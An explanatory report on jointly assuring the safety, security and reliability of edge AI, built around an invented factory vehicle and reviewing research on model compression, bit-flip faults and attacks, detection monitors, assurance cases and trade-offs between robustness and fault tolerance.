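# Assuring the safety, security and reliability of edge AI together

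## What is edge AI, and what must its assurance show?

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device that produces its data, such as a phone, a drone, a medical scanner or an industrial controller. The device feeds a camera image or a sensor reading through a learned model and acts on the result without waiting for a distant computer. Assurance means giving people good grounds for confidence that such a system will behave acceptably. It should not hurt anyone (safety), should withstand deliberate attack (security) and should keep working as intended (reliability). Each concern has its own specialists and standards. In edge AI, all three apply to one small device, and it is an open question whether the specialists should therefore make a single case for all three.

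An AI system is "edge" because of where it runs inference, the step in which a trained model turns a new input into an output. It can still rely on the cloud. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect in July 2026, describes edge AI as often hybrid, with the device doing the processing and the cloud supplying model updates, coordination, remote monitoring or a fallback. An assurance argument that covers only the device therefore leaves out part of the system. Edge systems also vary widely in size. *SoK*, a survey of edge AI security and safety (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), includes everything from wearable gadgets to small data centres on industrial sites.

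*A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) gives four main reasons why organisations run inference locally: response times are predictable, the system works without a network, bandwidth bills are lower, and sensitive images can stay on the device. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that local inference does not guarantee privacy, and that the costs of hardware, energy and fleet management can reduce the savings.

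An example is a factory vehicle that moves at 1.5 m/s and uses a compressed neural network on board to detect people in camera images. One inference takes 45 ms, and the result is due within 100 ms, in which time the vehicle travels 15 cm. The vehicle has a backup stop function, and the operator updates the model over a wireless link. The figures are invented but plausible. *Large Models for Small Devices* (Das, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists a compressed image classifier that needs 44.8 ms per image and 3 W on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer board. Detecting people usually takes more computation than classifying a whole image, so a real vehicle might need a more powerful board.

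### From training to update

Developers usually train the model centrally, because training takes far more computing than inference. Conventional edge devices still cannot support efficient training, according to *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026). When edge devices do take part in training, they typically use federated learning. Each device updates the model on its own data and sends the new parameters to a server, which merges them into one global model and sends it back (*Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, 2026). Wingarz and colleagues also describe training the model centrally and then fine-tuning it at the edge on private data.

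The trained network is often too large for the device, so the developers compress it. Pruning removes weights or whole channels that seem to matter little. Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, using the rule

q = clip(round(r / S) + Z, q_min, q_max),

where r is the original value, S the step size, Z an offset and q the stored integer, held within the range the chosen number of bits allows. With a step of 0.01 and no offset, a weight of 0.237 becomes the integer 24, and the device reads it back as 0.24. A model with seven billion parameters shrinks in this way from 28 GB at 32 bits to 7 GB at 8 bits.

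Rounding and cutting change the network that the developers trained, so evidence about the original does not automatically apply to the version on the device. Das and colleagues tested a language model that they had compressed and then partly repaired by fine-tuning. It scored 71% on a set of yes-or-no questions while giving the same answer to 97 out of 100. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the score over the two classes, was 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Test scores for the factory vehicle could be misleading in the same way. If most test images show an empty aisle, a detector that almost always reports "no person" will get a high score.

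Compression can also make a model larger and slower. In the same experiments, pruning made some language models' files 21–49% larger, because the pruned layers no longer fitted the storage format, and latency on a Raspberry Pi rose by as much as 3.4 times. Part of that rise came from longer answers, which a person detector does not produce. For image segmentation, pruning cut model size by nearly 80% with almost no loss of accuracy. Because the effects vary so much between models, it is safest to measure the compressed model on the board that will run it.

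To deploy the network, engineers translate it for a particular chip. If the chip's accelerator lacks an operation that the network needs, the software runs that step on the slower general-purpose processor. Once the device is in service, its inputs start to drift away from the training data. New work clothes, new shelving or a different lamp can be enough to cause this. When the operator retrains the model and sends out an update, the questions about compression and timing come up again for the new version.

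### How the edge differs from a data centre

Edge devices stand in public spaces, workshops and remote sites, where an attacker can reach them more easily than servers that a cloud provider keeps behind locked doors under one administration. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, warn that attackers can extract cryptographic keys, install malicious firmware, or cause malfunctions by manipulating the device's surroundings. Some attacks need no contact with the electronics. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that a pattern in a camera's view can mislead a vision system. For the factory vehicle, that pattern could be on a printed sheet stuck to the side of a pallet.

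Power and memory are scarce as well. The mid-range boards in the survey by Le and colleagues run on 5 to 25 W, while microcontrollers, at the bottom of the range, run on milliwatts and have less than a megabyte of fast working memory. Encryption, monitoring and redundant computation all use this limited power and memory, which is one reason why goals that seem compatible in principle can conflict in a device.

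Edge devices can keep working when they lose their network connection, which is much of their appeal, but while offline they miss security patches and send back no records, and their operator cannot see what they are doing. An edge fleet may also mix graphics processors, dedicated accelerators and general-purpose processors from several generations, whereas a cloud operator can standardise on a few server types. Le and colleagues point out that older accelerators run into memory limits or unsupported operations with newer kinds of neural network. The same model file can therefore meet a processing deadline on one vehicle but not on another.

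Updates add to the variety. Some devices receive a new model immediately, some receive it only when they reconnect, and some have hardware that cannot run it. Wingarz and colleagues expect many versions of a model to coexist, which makes monitoring harder, especially where different authorities are responsible for different devices. A factory with two kinds of board and three model versions has up to six combinations to justify. These arguments are based on the structure of edge systems, not on incident counts, so they show where assurance has more to cover but not how often failures occur. An advantage of this structure is that a fleet of independent devices has no central server whose failure would stop them all.

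### Dependability, and how failures come about

Engineers had a common vocabulary for these concerns long before edge AI. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. It also defines dependability as the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, which works better as a test. Dependability has five attributes, and security adds a sixth, confidentiality.

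| Attribute | Meaning | On the factory vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The vehicle can drive when the shift begins |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Detection stays correct and on time through the shift |
| Safety | No catastrophic consequences for users or the environment | The vehicle injures nobody |
| Integrity | No improper alteration of the system | The model on board is the one the operator released |
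| Maintainability | Ability to undergo repair and modification | The operator can replace the model without upsetting the rest |
| Confidentiality | No unauthorized disclosure of information | Images of workers stay private |

Security in this scheme combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, with availability limited to authorized actions. Integrity and availability are also attributes of dependability. Safety and security share no named attribute, but altering the model weakens both.

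In the same account, a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. Suppose that quantization has left the vehicle's network poor at recognising people who crouch. This fault stays dormant while everyone in view stands upright. When a mechanic crouches to pick up a bolt, the image activates the fault, and wrong values, which are errors, spread through the network's layers. The network fails when these errors reach its output and it reports "no person". That failure is an external fault for the motion controller, which relies on the network and so holds its speed. If nothing else intervenes, the vehicle drives at the mechanic, which is a failure of the whole system.

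Most errors do not cause a failure. The system may interpret the next image correctly in time, or the backup stop function may halt the vehicle. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error causes a failure depends on the system's redundancy, some of it unintended, and on whether the system ever uses the incorrect part of its state.

An attack fits the same chain. It is a malicious external fault, and it can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one take effect. If the vehicle loads model files without checking who signed them, the missing check is the vulnerability, and a doctored file can produce the same "no person" output as the careless quantization. The attack and the accident start differently, because an attacker chooses the moment, but from that output onwards they follow the same path, so a measure that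 interrupts it may help against both.

### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Even a highly reliable system can be unsafe. Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a chemical plant that fulfils its mission by reliably making its product, but releases toxic material into the surroundings. A system can also be safe without being reliable if it has a fail-safe design, in which parts may fail often but every failure leaves the system in a harmless state. If the factory vehicle's detector crashed several times an hour and the vehicle braked to a standstill each time, it would be a nuisance but hurt nobody, provided that it was safe to stop there.

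Reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system either. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent, they generated spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would indicate landing, so the software shut the engines down too early. The craft crashed even though its legs and software both met their requirements. The factory vehicle could have a similar accident. Its network might produce each result in 45 ms, as specified, while the loaded vehicle's stopping distance exceeds the camera's range.

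The two accounts differ on whether anything failed on the lander. Leveson defines failure against specified requirements, so by her definition the components did not fail and the accident arose from their interaction. Avižienis and colleagues also count a service as failed when its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for, so by their definition there was a failure, and the fault was in the specification. The broader definition seems more useful for learned models, because nobody can completely specify what a person looks like to a camera, and a detector may therefore meet every written requirement and still miss someone.

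### What people mean by "safety"

"Safety" is used in two senses. In engineering, it means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Wingarz and colleagues object that technical work often reduces safety to dependability and overlooks the effects of AI on society, so they also include biased, toxic or manipulative output and harmful advice. These additions fit a phone assistant better than a factory vehicle, though some failures can be unsafe in both senses. A detector that misses people with darker skin more often than others is both discriminatory and physically dangerous. Because the word is ambiguous, two teams may each report that they have "assessed safety" when one has tested a stopping distance and the other has checked a chatbot for insulting output.

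Chinese technical writing has long used one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as Zhao (2026) explains in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all *anquan* is the same"). When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the usual Chinese translations could not show the change. Zhao wants a separate word for security, *anbao*, and borrows a rule of thumb from the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that safety concerns harm the system does to its environment, while security concerns harm the environment does to the system. Zhao does not offer this as a complete definition, and one event can involve both kinds of harm, as when an intruder disables a train's brakes.

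### What an assurance case contains

People who have to approve a system want an argument as well as test reports. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes an assurance case as a way to justify claims about a system by an argument based on evidence. For the factory vehicle, the top claim might be that the vehicle will not injure anyone on the factory floor. The argument divides this into three claims: the network reports every person in the vehicle's path within 100 ms, the vehicle can stop in the distance that remains, and the backup stop function covers the cases when the network is wrong or late. The evidence consists of detection tests on the compressed model, timing measurements on the actual board, and braking trials with a full load. Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps of the argument to be deductive, so that a claim must be true if everything beneath it is. This standard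 is demanding and can require extra evidence. The vehicle's case, for example, would need evidence that the backup still detects people when the network fails to.

A case also states its context, the conditions under which the claim holds. For the vehicle these include the speed of 1.5 m/s, the lighting in the hall, the type of board and the version of the model. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the top-level claim covers the system only "while operating within its defined scope", but throughout its lifecycle. These two conditions are hard to reconcile for edge AI, because each update changes something assumed in that scope. Context also matters when a manufacturer assembles its case from those of its suppliers, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends. The supplier of the network can vouch for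 detection rates under stated conditions, but not for the safety of a vehicle it has never seen, because safety is largely meaningful at the level of the system, as *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) points out.

Most assurance cases focus on one concern, whether safety, security, availability or maintenance, according to *Ethical Assurance* (2021). Multi-concern assurance covers several concerns and how they affect one another. Engineers can write one combined case or coordinate separate ones, but either way they also examine the assumptions that one specialist makes and another has to defend. For example, the vehicle's safety case relies on the assumption that the model on board is the one the engineers tested, which only security evidence can support.

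In Zhao's example, the safety case for an automated vehicle claims that the designers have countered every hazard they identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on wireless updates and installs software that changes a threshold in the perception system. In assurance cases, this possibility is a defeater, a reason why a claim may be false even though the evidence for it is sound. The hazard analysis may contain no mistakes, and a reviewer who examined only that analysis would have no reason to ask how the vehicle verifies its updates.

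## How does a problem in one concern become a problem in another?

Zhao's hypothetical intruder changes a perception threshold through the update channel. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek did something similar to a real car, taking over parts of a Jeep Cherokee through the internet while a journalist was driving it miles away. According to PBS, they could disable the transmission and, in some circumstances, disable the brakes and control the steering.

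Two researchers broke into a Jeep through its radio. The radio's software could give outsiders access to the vehicle's control systems, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), a notice from the US road safety regulator. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* describes how the researchers moved from the radio to other systems and cut the transmission and later the brakes, and how the Jeep ended up in a ditch. The regulator had no reports of crashes or injuries among other owners. Fiat Chrysler released a software update, but owners had to install it themselves or take the car to a dealer. The cellular provider then closed the open port on the radios remotely, which ended the long-range risk without any action by the owners.

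NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), completed by Fiat Chrysler, covers 1,416,903 vehicles with a security flaw in the radio. The company noted that the attack exploiting it had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to program. It recalled the vehicles but said it had not determined that the flaw was a "defect" under US vehicle safety law. An engineer who examined only the brakes would have had little reason to look at the radio. The attack did not involve a learned model, so the case is evidence about connected vehicles in general. The factory vehicle has a similar route from its wireless update link to its motion controller.

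### Four relations, and a test on reliability

*A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) compared methods that treat safety and security together. Later work takes four relations between the two from this survey. The table applies each relation to edge AI, with a tentative extension to reliability in the last column.

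| Relation | Meaning | Safety and security | With reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | One concern requires the other | Detection tests support the vehicle's safety claim only if nobody can swap the model | A drone that cannot stop safely in mid-air is safe only while its detector keeps working |
| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one concern helps the other | The backup stop function limits the harm from a poor model and from a doctored one | A signature check catches a damaged download as well as a malicious one |
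| Antagonism | A measure for one concern harms the other | A remote diagnostic port helps engineers find hazards and gives attackers a way in | Braking at every doubtful image is safe, but the vehicle delivers very little |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | A padded bumper makes no difference to who can read stored images | Nor do longer-lasting wheel bearings |

The diagnostic port example comes from Zhao's *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which also lists emergency passwords and update channels. Similar conflicts occur in cars without AI. *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mentions a luxury car that unlocks its doors after it rolls over, which helps rescuers but also thieves.

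Security can also depend on safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a model's predictable biases, which an adversary can exploit. If a patrol robot used the factory vehicle's detector, which is worse at detecting people who are crouching, an intruder who knew this could crouch to avoid being detected.

Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, make the definitions more precise by applying them to undesirable events. One event depends on another if the second always leads to the first. For example, undermining the safety case depends on swapping the model, because the detection tests never apply to the new network. An injury does not depend on the swap, because the backup may still stop the vehicle. Two events reinforce each other if neither can lead to the accident without the other. If the vehicle hits somebody only when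 the detector misses a person and an intruder has also switched off the backup, better detection makes the intrusion less dangerous, and better access control makes the misses less dangerous.

Kolb and colleagues call two events independent only if the chance of both equals the product of their separate chances and the events don't reinforce each other. Sun and colleagues use the word more loosely, for measures that engineers design without considering the other concern. The looser sense is risky in an assurance case because a team that had never looked for a link between the Jeep's radio and its brakes could have called them independent.

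The scheme extends to reliability without new relations, because the stricter definitions concern events, and a detector crash is an event. It does need a clear distinction between safety and reliability. Kolb and colleagues define safety as the absence of unintended failures, so even a harmless one counts as a safety problem. The relation can also differ between devices. The drone in the table needs a working detector to be safe, but a vehicle that can brake to a harmless standstill does not. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) found in a case study that the same events can interact in different ways even within one system.

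Analyzing concerns in pairs can also miss a problem that involves all three. Encrypting the messages inside a vehicle protects the brakes from false commands, but it takes processor time. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, warn that strong encryption on a small controller can cause missed deadlines, and a late braking command is a safety problem. An analyst who examined security with safety, and then security with reliability, could approve the encryption in the first analysis and not recognize that the delay found in the second affects safety.

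### A changed bit in the stored weights

The factory vehicle stores each weight of its network as an 8-bit integer. A weight of 0.24 is stored as 24, or 00011000 in binary. Flipping the last bit changes the integer to 25 and the weight to 0.25, which hardly matters. But if the first bit flips, the integer becomes −104 and the weight −1.04, because that bit carries the sign. The accelerator then multiplies incoming values by the wrong weight, the errors pass from layer to layer, and the score for "person" may drop below the detection threshold. If it does, the network fails to detect the person in the aisle and the vehicle holds its speed.

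Natural radiation can flip such a bit, and so can a supply voltage lowered by the designers to save power. An attacker can flip it deliberately by disturbing the power supply, aiming an electromagnetic pulse at the chip, or running software that disturbs neighbouring memory cells (Rowhammer). The memory contains −104 in every case, and nothing in it shows the cause. A defence that detects or corrects the wrong number can therefore work against both accidents and attacks.

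Showing that a defence works against random bit flips takes different evidence from showing that it works against an attacker. An analysis of random faults needs the average loss of accuracy over the sets of bits that chance might flip, which engineers can estimate by flipping random bits in a simulation. They can also expose chips to radiation, count the flips and estimate how many a fleet will have in a year. An attacker can choose which bits to flip, so an analysis of attacks needs the largest loss of accuracy from any set of bits the attacker can reach.

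These two numbers can differ greatly. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. A random flip has about a 1 in 93 million chance of hitting any particular one of those 13 bits.

An attacker can also choose when to cause an error. An error that lasts for a single image does harm only if somebody is in the vehicle's path at that moment, which might be true of one image in a thousand on a quiet shift. An attacker who can see the aisle can wait until somebody is in the path.

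Error-correcting memory can work well against random faults but poorly against deliberate ones. A common version adds 8 check bits to each 64-bit word of data and can correct one flipped bit per word. This is usually enough for random flips, which seldom land in the same word, but an attacker can flip several bits in one word. Correcting t flips takes roughly t × log₂(n) check bits, where n is the length of the word including its check bits. For 64 bits of data that is about 7 check bits per flip, so correcting one flip takes 11% more memory and correcting four takes 44% more. The common version would do very well in a test with scattered random flips, but that result would be almost no evidence of how well it resists attacks.

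### Two systems for both kinds of flip

*AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2025) uses one fault model for both soft errors, which are transient bit changes that leave the hardware undamaged, and bit flips that an attacker induces. The method is for devices that split a neural network's layers between several accelerators. A search program tries many ways to split the layers, flips bits at random in each, and looks for those with low latency, low energy use and little loss of accuracy. Layers that are sensitive to bit flips tend to end up on the more reliable accelerators. If accuracy later drops by more than 1%, the device repeats the search.

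Debnath and colleagues simulated faults in the early layers of three image classifiers. Each of the four lowest bits in a 16-bit number had a 20% chance of flipping, which changes about 59% of the numbers exposed to it. When both weights and inputs were faulty, AlexNet scored 69.2% with their method and 41.5% with an existing tool that ignores faults. This gain of 27.7 percentage points was the largest of the three. ResNet18 rose from 70.5% to 81.2%. The researchers reported average increases of 9.7% in latency and 4.3% in energy use, but SqueezeNet, a small network, used 29–40% more energy.

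The simulated attacker is weak. It flips bits at random, and flipping the four lowest bits can change a 16-bit number by at most 15 steps out of 65,536. Debnath and colleagues leave out the high-order bits because errors there need protection beyond the choice of chip. Their results are good evidence about frequent small errors, whatever the cause, but not about an attacker who picks the 13 worst bits. The repeated search is also difficult in practice because it requires measuring accuracy. Nobody labels the vehicle's camera images during a shift, so the vehicle would have to stop now and then to run a stored test set.

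BARE-AI looks for the effects of flips on the network's behaviour. Rahaman and colleagues add counters to the accelerator that summarise each layer's output, for example the share of values near zero and the distance from a stored profile of the clean model. A classifier reads these summaries and decides whether the weights have changed. If they have, the system picks out the layers that have shifted most and computes, for each weight w in them,

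z = (w − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that layer's weights in the clean model. It replaces any weight that has a very large positive or negative z with μ. In a layer where most weights lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the corrupted −1.04 would stand out. The repair would set it to the mean, perhaps 0, because the system keeps no copy of the original 0.24.

Rahaman and colleagues tested both random bit flips, which cut the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 from 80% to 47%, and flips chosen by a search for sensitive bits, which cut it to 22%. The monitor's detection accuracy was 89% for the random flips and 95% for the chosen ones, so the more damaging flips were also easier to detect. Its accuracy was lowest, at 70–75%, for flips in the low-order bits of floating-point numbers, which do less damage. When the team simulated attackers who knew what the monitor measured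 and tried to stay below its threshold, detection remained at 93.8% or better. A security argument needs tests against such attackers, though it would be stronger if outsiders had run them.

Repair was less consistent. After 20 flips, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 5.2% to 72.5%, close to the original 75.3%. After 100 sign flips in the largest weights of ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, it raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the attack. The paper also reports a "recovery accuracy" of 94.1% for ResNet-18 from the same 29.3%, which is hard to reconcile with 46.9%. The language model Llama-3.2-1B went from 22% to 27%.

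The monitor makes inference about 10% slower and adds less than 3% to energy use. The slowdown would take the factory vehicle from 45 ms to about 50 ms, well within its deadline. However, both figures are for a tiny neural network designed for the chip. The detection scores come from a much larger set of classifiers running on a graphics card, so the tiny network may be less accurate.

False alarms could also be a nuisance. The rate was 4.2% in the test with single random flips. If that rate applied to every image, a vehicle that processed ten images a second would have a false alarm every two or three seconds. Harmless changes in the input, such as a new lamp in the hall, would also alter the layers' outputs, but Rahaman and colleagues have not yet tested how the monitor reacts to them.

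The monitor also needs protection from attack. Its data sit in a few kilobytes of on-chip memory, which Rowhammer cannot disturb. On-chip memory offers less protection against voltage disturbances and electromagnetic pulses, and an attacker with physical access to an edge device may be able to use either. Because the monitor is so small, its designers could build three copies of the classifier and take a majority vote.

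### A missed person

A vehicle with intact weights can still drive at a mechanic. Low sun through a loading door may have washed out the camera image. The inputs may have drifted, for example because of new work clothes. Or somebody may have created an adversarial example by sticking a printed pattern on a nearby pallet to lower the detector's score. In each case the misleading values enter with the image, and the network again outputs "no person".

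Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, calls this problem "cross-layer ambiguity". A drop in a classifier's confidence can come from a drifting sensor, an unfamiliar input, malicious software, corrupted memory or an overheated chip, and each needs a different remedy. The wrong remedy can prolong the failure or make it worse. An operator who mistakes the printed pattern for drift may start collecting images for retraining while the pattern stays on the pallet. If the vehicle's software misdiagnoses a corrupted weight as glare and switches to a second camera that feeds the same network, it will keep failing to detect people.

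A laser scanner that measures distance is largely unaffected by work clothes and printed patterns, and it can stop the vehicle whatever caused the camera's error. The assurance case still has to treat the causes separately. For glare, engineers can find out how many hours a year the sun shines through the door, drive the vehicle at those times and count the misses. For drift, they can label a sample of recent images every month. Printed patterns have no natural rate of occurrence to measure. Testers can try to design one that fools the camera, but if they fail, they have shown only that their own methods did not work.

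Darvishi proposes to find the cause of a failure by combining readings from the sensors, the model, the processor, the memory and the temperature gauges. The system estimates how likely each cause is, chooses a remedy that stays within limits on latency, energy and risk, and checks whether it helped. Darvishi accepts that some failures will remain ambiguous. Attacks may be especially hard to identify, because an attacker has good reason to disguise them as innocent problems such as glare.

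### A late result

The factory vehicle's neural network normally takes 45 ms to run, and the limit is 100 ms. When the chip gets too hot, it lowers its clock speed, and at half speed inference takes 90 ms, still within the limit. A background program that uploads logs might have the same effect by taking up half the processor. If both happen at once, inference takes 180 ms, and the vehicle travels 27 cm before the result arrives, instead of the 15 cm the engineers allowed for. An attacker can cause the same delay with a flooding attack, sending so many messages that the processor is busy handling them or the detector's result has to queue on the vehicle's internal network.

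Ranjbar and colleagues describe INDRA, a monitor that learns the normal traffic on a car's internal network and flags anything else. In tests that included flooding, it detected more than 80% of many kinds of attack, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Because it learns only from normal traffic, it might also flag a broken component that sends messages nonstop, but it could not distinguish a faulty component from a hijacked one.

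A simpler defence is a timer that brakes the vehicle whenever 100 ms pass without a new result. It works for heat, competing software and flooding, as long as the timer and the brakes do not depend on the overloaded processor or network. To estimate how often heat or competing software will trigger the timer, engineers can run the vehicle in a heated chamber and measure the load from the programs they installed. For flooding, they have to show how much traffic an outsider could get onto the network and what would block any more.

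The timer also lets anyone who can flood the network stop the vehicle at will. In a factory with forty such vehicles, that could halt production without hurting anybody.

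## Which dependability goals conflict, and what do measurements show?

The timer that brakes the factory vehicle when a result is late protects people but disrupts production. What engineers can do about such a conflict depends on its cause. Some goals conflict in principle, as when a door must open in a fire but stay locked against intruders. Others compete for processor time, memory or energy. Goals can also conflict inside a neural network, where the same weights have to serve both.

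### Conflicts of principle

A push bar removes most of the conflict over the door by letting anyone inside leave without a key while people outside still need one to enter. It works because the designers replaced "open" and "locked" with more exact requirements about who may pass and in which direction. An accomplice inside can still open the door, but that is a much smaller problem. An electronic lock that releases when the fire alarm sounds is harder to get right, since anyone who can set off the alarm can get in. Preventing this would require telling real fires from false alarms, which no sensor does perfectly.

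The factory vehicle has a similar problem when the camera image is unclear. Suppose, using invented figures, that it brakes when the detector's score for "person" exceeds 0.5, misses 20 people in 10,000 and makes 5 needless stops per shift. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might cut the misses to 5 but raise the needless stops to 40. A better detector might reduce the conflict, with 5 misses and 10 needless stops, but somebody will still have to choose the threshold as long as the detector makes mistakes.

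After an accident, investigators want the camera images, but workers may not want the vehicle to record them all day. The vehicle could keep only the last 30 seconds before each hard stop, which would satisfy both groups most of the time, but it would then have no images of a collision in which it never braked. Prompt security patching also conflicts with careful re-approval of every change.

### Conflicts inside the model

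Adversarial training, which mixes deliberately altered inputs into the training data, can make a network harder to fool. In small experiments, it has also made networks less tolerant of hardware faults.

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, studied adversarial training, pruning and faults together. Their network has three convolutional layers and classifies MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. After ten passes through the training data, the adversarially trained versions had five more passes with both ordinary and altered images, to minimise

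L = ½ (L_clean + L_adversarial),

the average of the network's loss, or error, on the two sorts of image. To alter an image, the attack takes 40 small steps. At each step it shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that increases the network's error, and it never moves a pixel more than 0.3 from its original value on a scale from 0 to 1. This attack is called projected gradient descent.

Dangarikar and Merkel then pruned some of the adversarially trained networks by removing the 20, 40, 60 or 80% of weights closest to zero, and retrained them. Finally, they simulated stuck-at-zero faults, in which a weight becomes permanently zero. They disabled weights in steps of 10% until 80% had failed, and repeated the whole experiment five times. The table gives the average accuracy of the adversarially trained networks in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

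| Weights pruned | Ordinary images, no faults | Attacked images, no faults | Ordinary images, 40% faults | Attacked images, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4 ± 0.2 | 91.2 ± 0.9 | 70.4 ± 31.1 | 60.5 ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 98.4 ± 0.1 | 92.3 ± 1.5 | 80.9 ± 13.8 | 71.1 ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 98.3 ± 0.2 | 91.3 ± 1.3 | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 81.1 ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 98.4 ± 0.2 | 92.3 ± 1.3 | 89.1 ± 7.0 | 79.0 ± 7.4 |
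| 80% | 98.3 ± 0.2 | 89.6 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 17.0 | 54.8 ± 17.8 |

With 80% of the weights stuck at zero, every version scored 11–13%, hardly better than guessing among ten digits.

The conflict is that, as faults accumulated, the adversarially trained networks lost accuracy earlier than networks with only ordinary training. The gap became clear beyond 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel graph this comparison but don't list the accuracies. The adversarially trained networks also had five extra training passes, so the altered images may not be the only cause of the earlier loss.

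Without faults, pruning made almost no difference. At 40% faults, the averages range from 70.4% to 93.6% with no clear pattern, and individual runs varied enormously. The unpruned network's average is 23 points below that of the network with 40% of its weights pruned, but this difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning did not significantly increase sensitivity to faults, but with five runs, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction.

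The variation means that the damage depends heavily on which weights fail. The worst cases can be rare. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials in which random bits were flipped in OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, at a rate of about one bit in 3,300. The model's predictions collapsed in 26 trials (5.2%) but stayed close to normal in most. In some of the collapses, a single flipped bit was enough to cause the damage.

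Five runs would have a 77% chance of missing a collapse that happens in 5.2% of runs, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 57 runs. If forty factory vehicles had faults this severe and their detectors were as fragile as OPT-125M, about two would have a useless detector while the fleet's average still looked good.

Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019) found earlier evidence of the conflict in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*. When they raised the share of faulty parameters from 50% to 90%, an adversarially trained network lost 26.93% in accuracy, while a network trained with Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises large weights, lost 1.14%. This comparison probably overstates how much adversarial training reduces fault tolerance, because regularisation itself makes a network more tolerant of faults. An ordinary network would have been a fairer baseline.

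Duddu and colleagues mostly measured fault tolerance indirectly, using the gap between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the gap was 9.3 points for ordinary training and 17.2 for adversarial training. For a simple network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the gaps were nearly the same, at 8.6 and 8.8 points respectively. The gap is a weak substitute for injecting faults, because even a network that guesses at random has no gap.

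Both papers offer an explanation. Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesise that adversarial training moves the network's decision boundaries away from the training images, and that faults push them back. Duddu and colleagues found that the weights of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network varied about four times as much as those of the regularised one, and a network that relies heavily on a few large weights will perform much worse if one of them fails.

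It is uncertain how far these results apply to a person detector, which is much larger than the digit classifier and processes more complicated images. Dangarikar and Merkel also simulated the faults in software, and 20% of weights stuck at zero is far more damage than stray radiation would do to ordinary memory. Still, two groups found an effect in the same direction with different networks and training methods, which is a good reason to repeat the fault tests after adversarial training. But the vehicle's engineers can't predict from these results how much fault tolerance the detector will lose.

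#### Compression in larger models

Compression can also weaken a network against attack, and there is a theory of why. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied networks that are easy to compress because a few neurons or directions dominate each layer. Suppose one layer multiplies signals by 1 in each of four directions, and another multiplies them by 2 in one direction and by 0 in the other three. The squared multipliers sum to 4 in both layers. The second layer is easy to compress because three of its directions contribute nothing, but it doubles any small alteration that an attacker aligns with the remaining direction.

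For a layer with weight matrix W, they prove that

‖W‖₂ ≤ [(1 − ε) / (1 − β)] · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F,

where ‖W‖₂ is the largest amplification, ‖W‖_F the overall size of the weights, h the number of directions and k the number that dominate. The term ε measures how much lies outside the dominant directions, and β how unequal the dominant ones are. As k falls, the limit rises. In the example it goes from 1 to 4, although the actual amplification rises only to 2.

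A higher limit does not prove that an attack will succeed, so Barsbey and colleagues also tested networks, including modern image encoders. Attacks exploited the dominant directions, and adversarial training did not remove the weakness. These findings are compatible with the results on handwritten digits, because Dangarikar and Merkel removed individual small weights, while Barsbey and colleagues studied whole neurons and directions. Pruning made networks easier to attack in some earlier experiments and harder in others.

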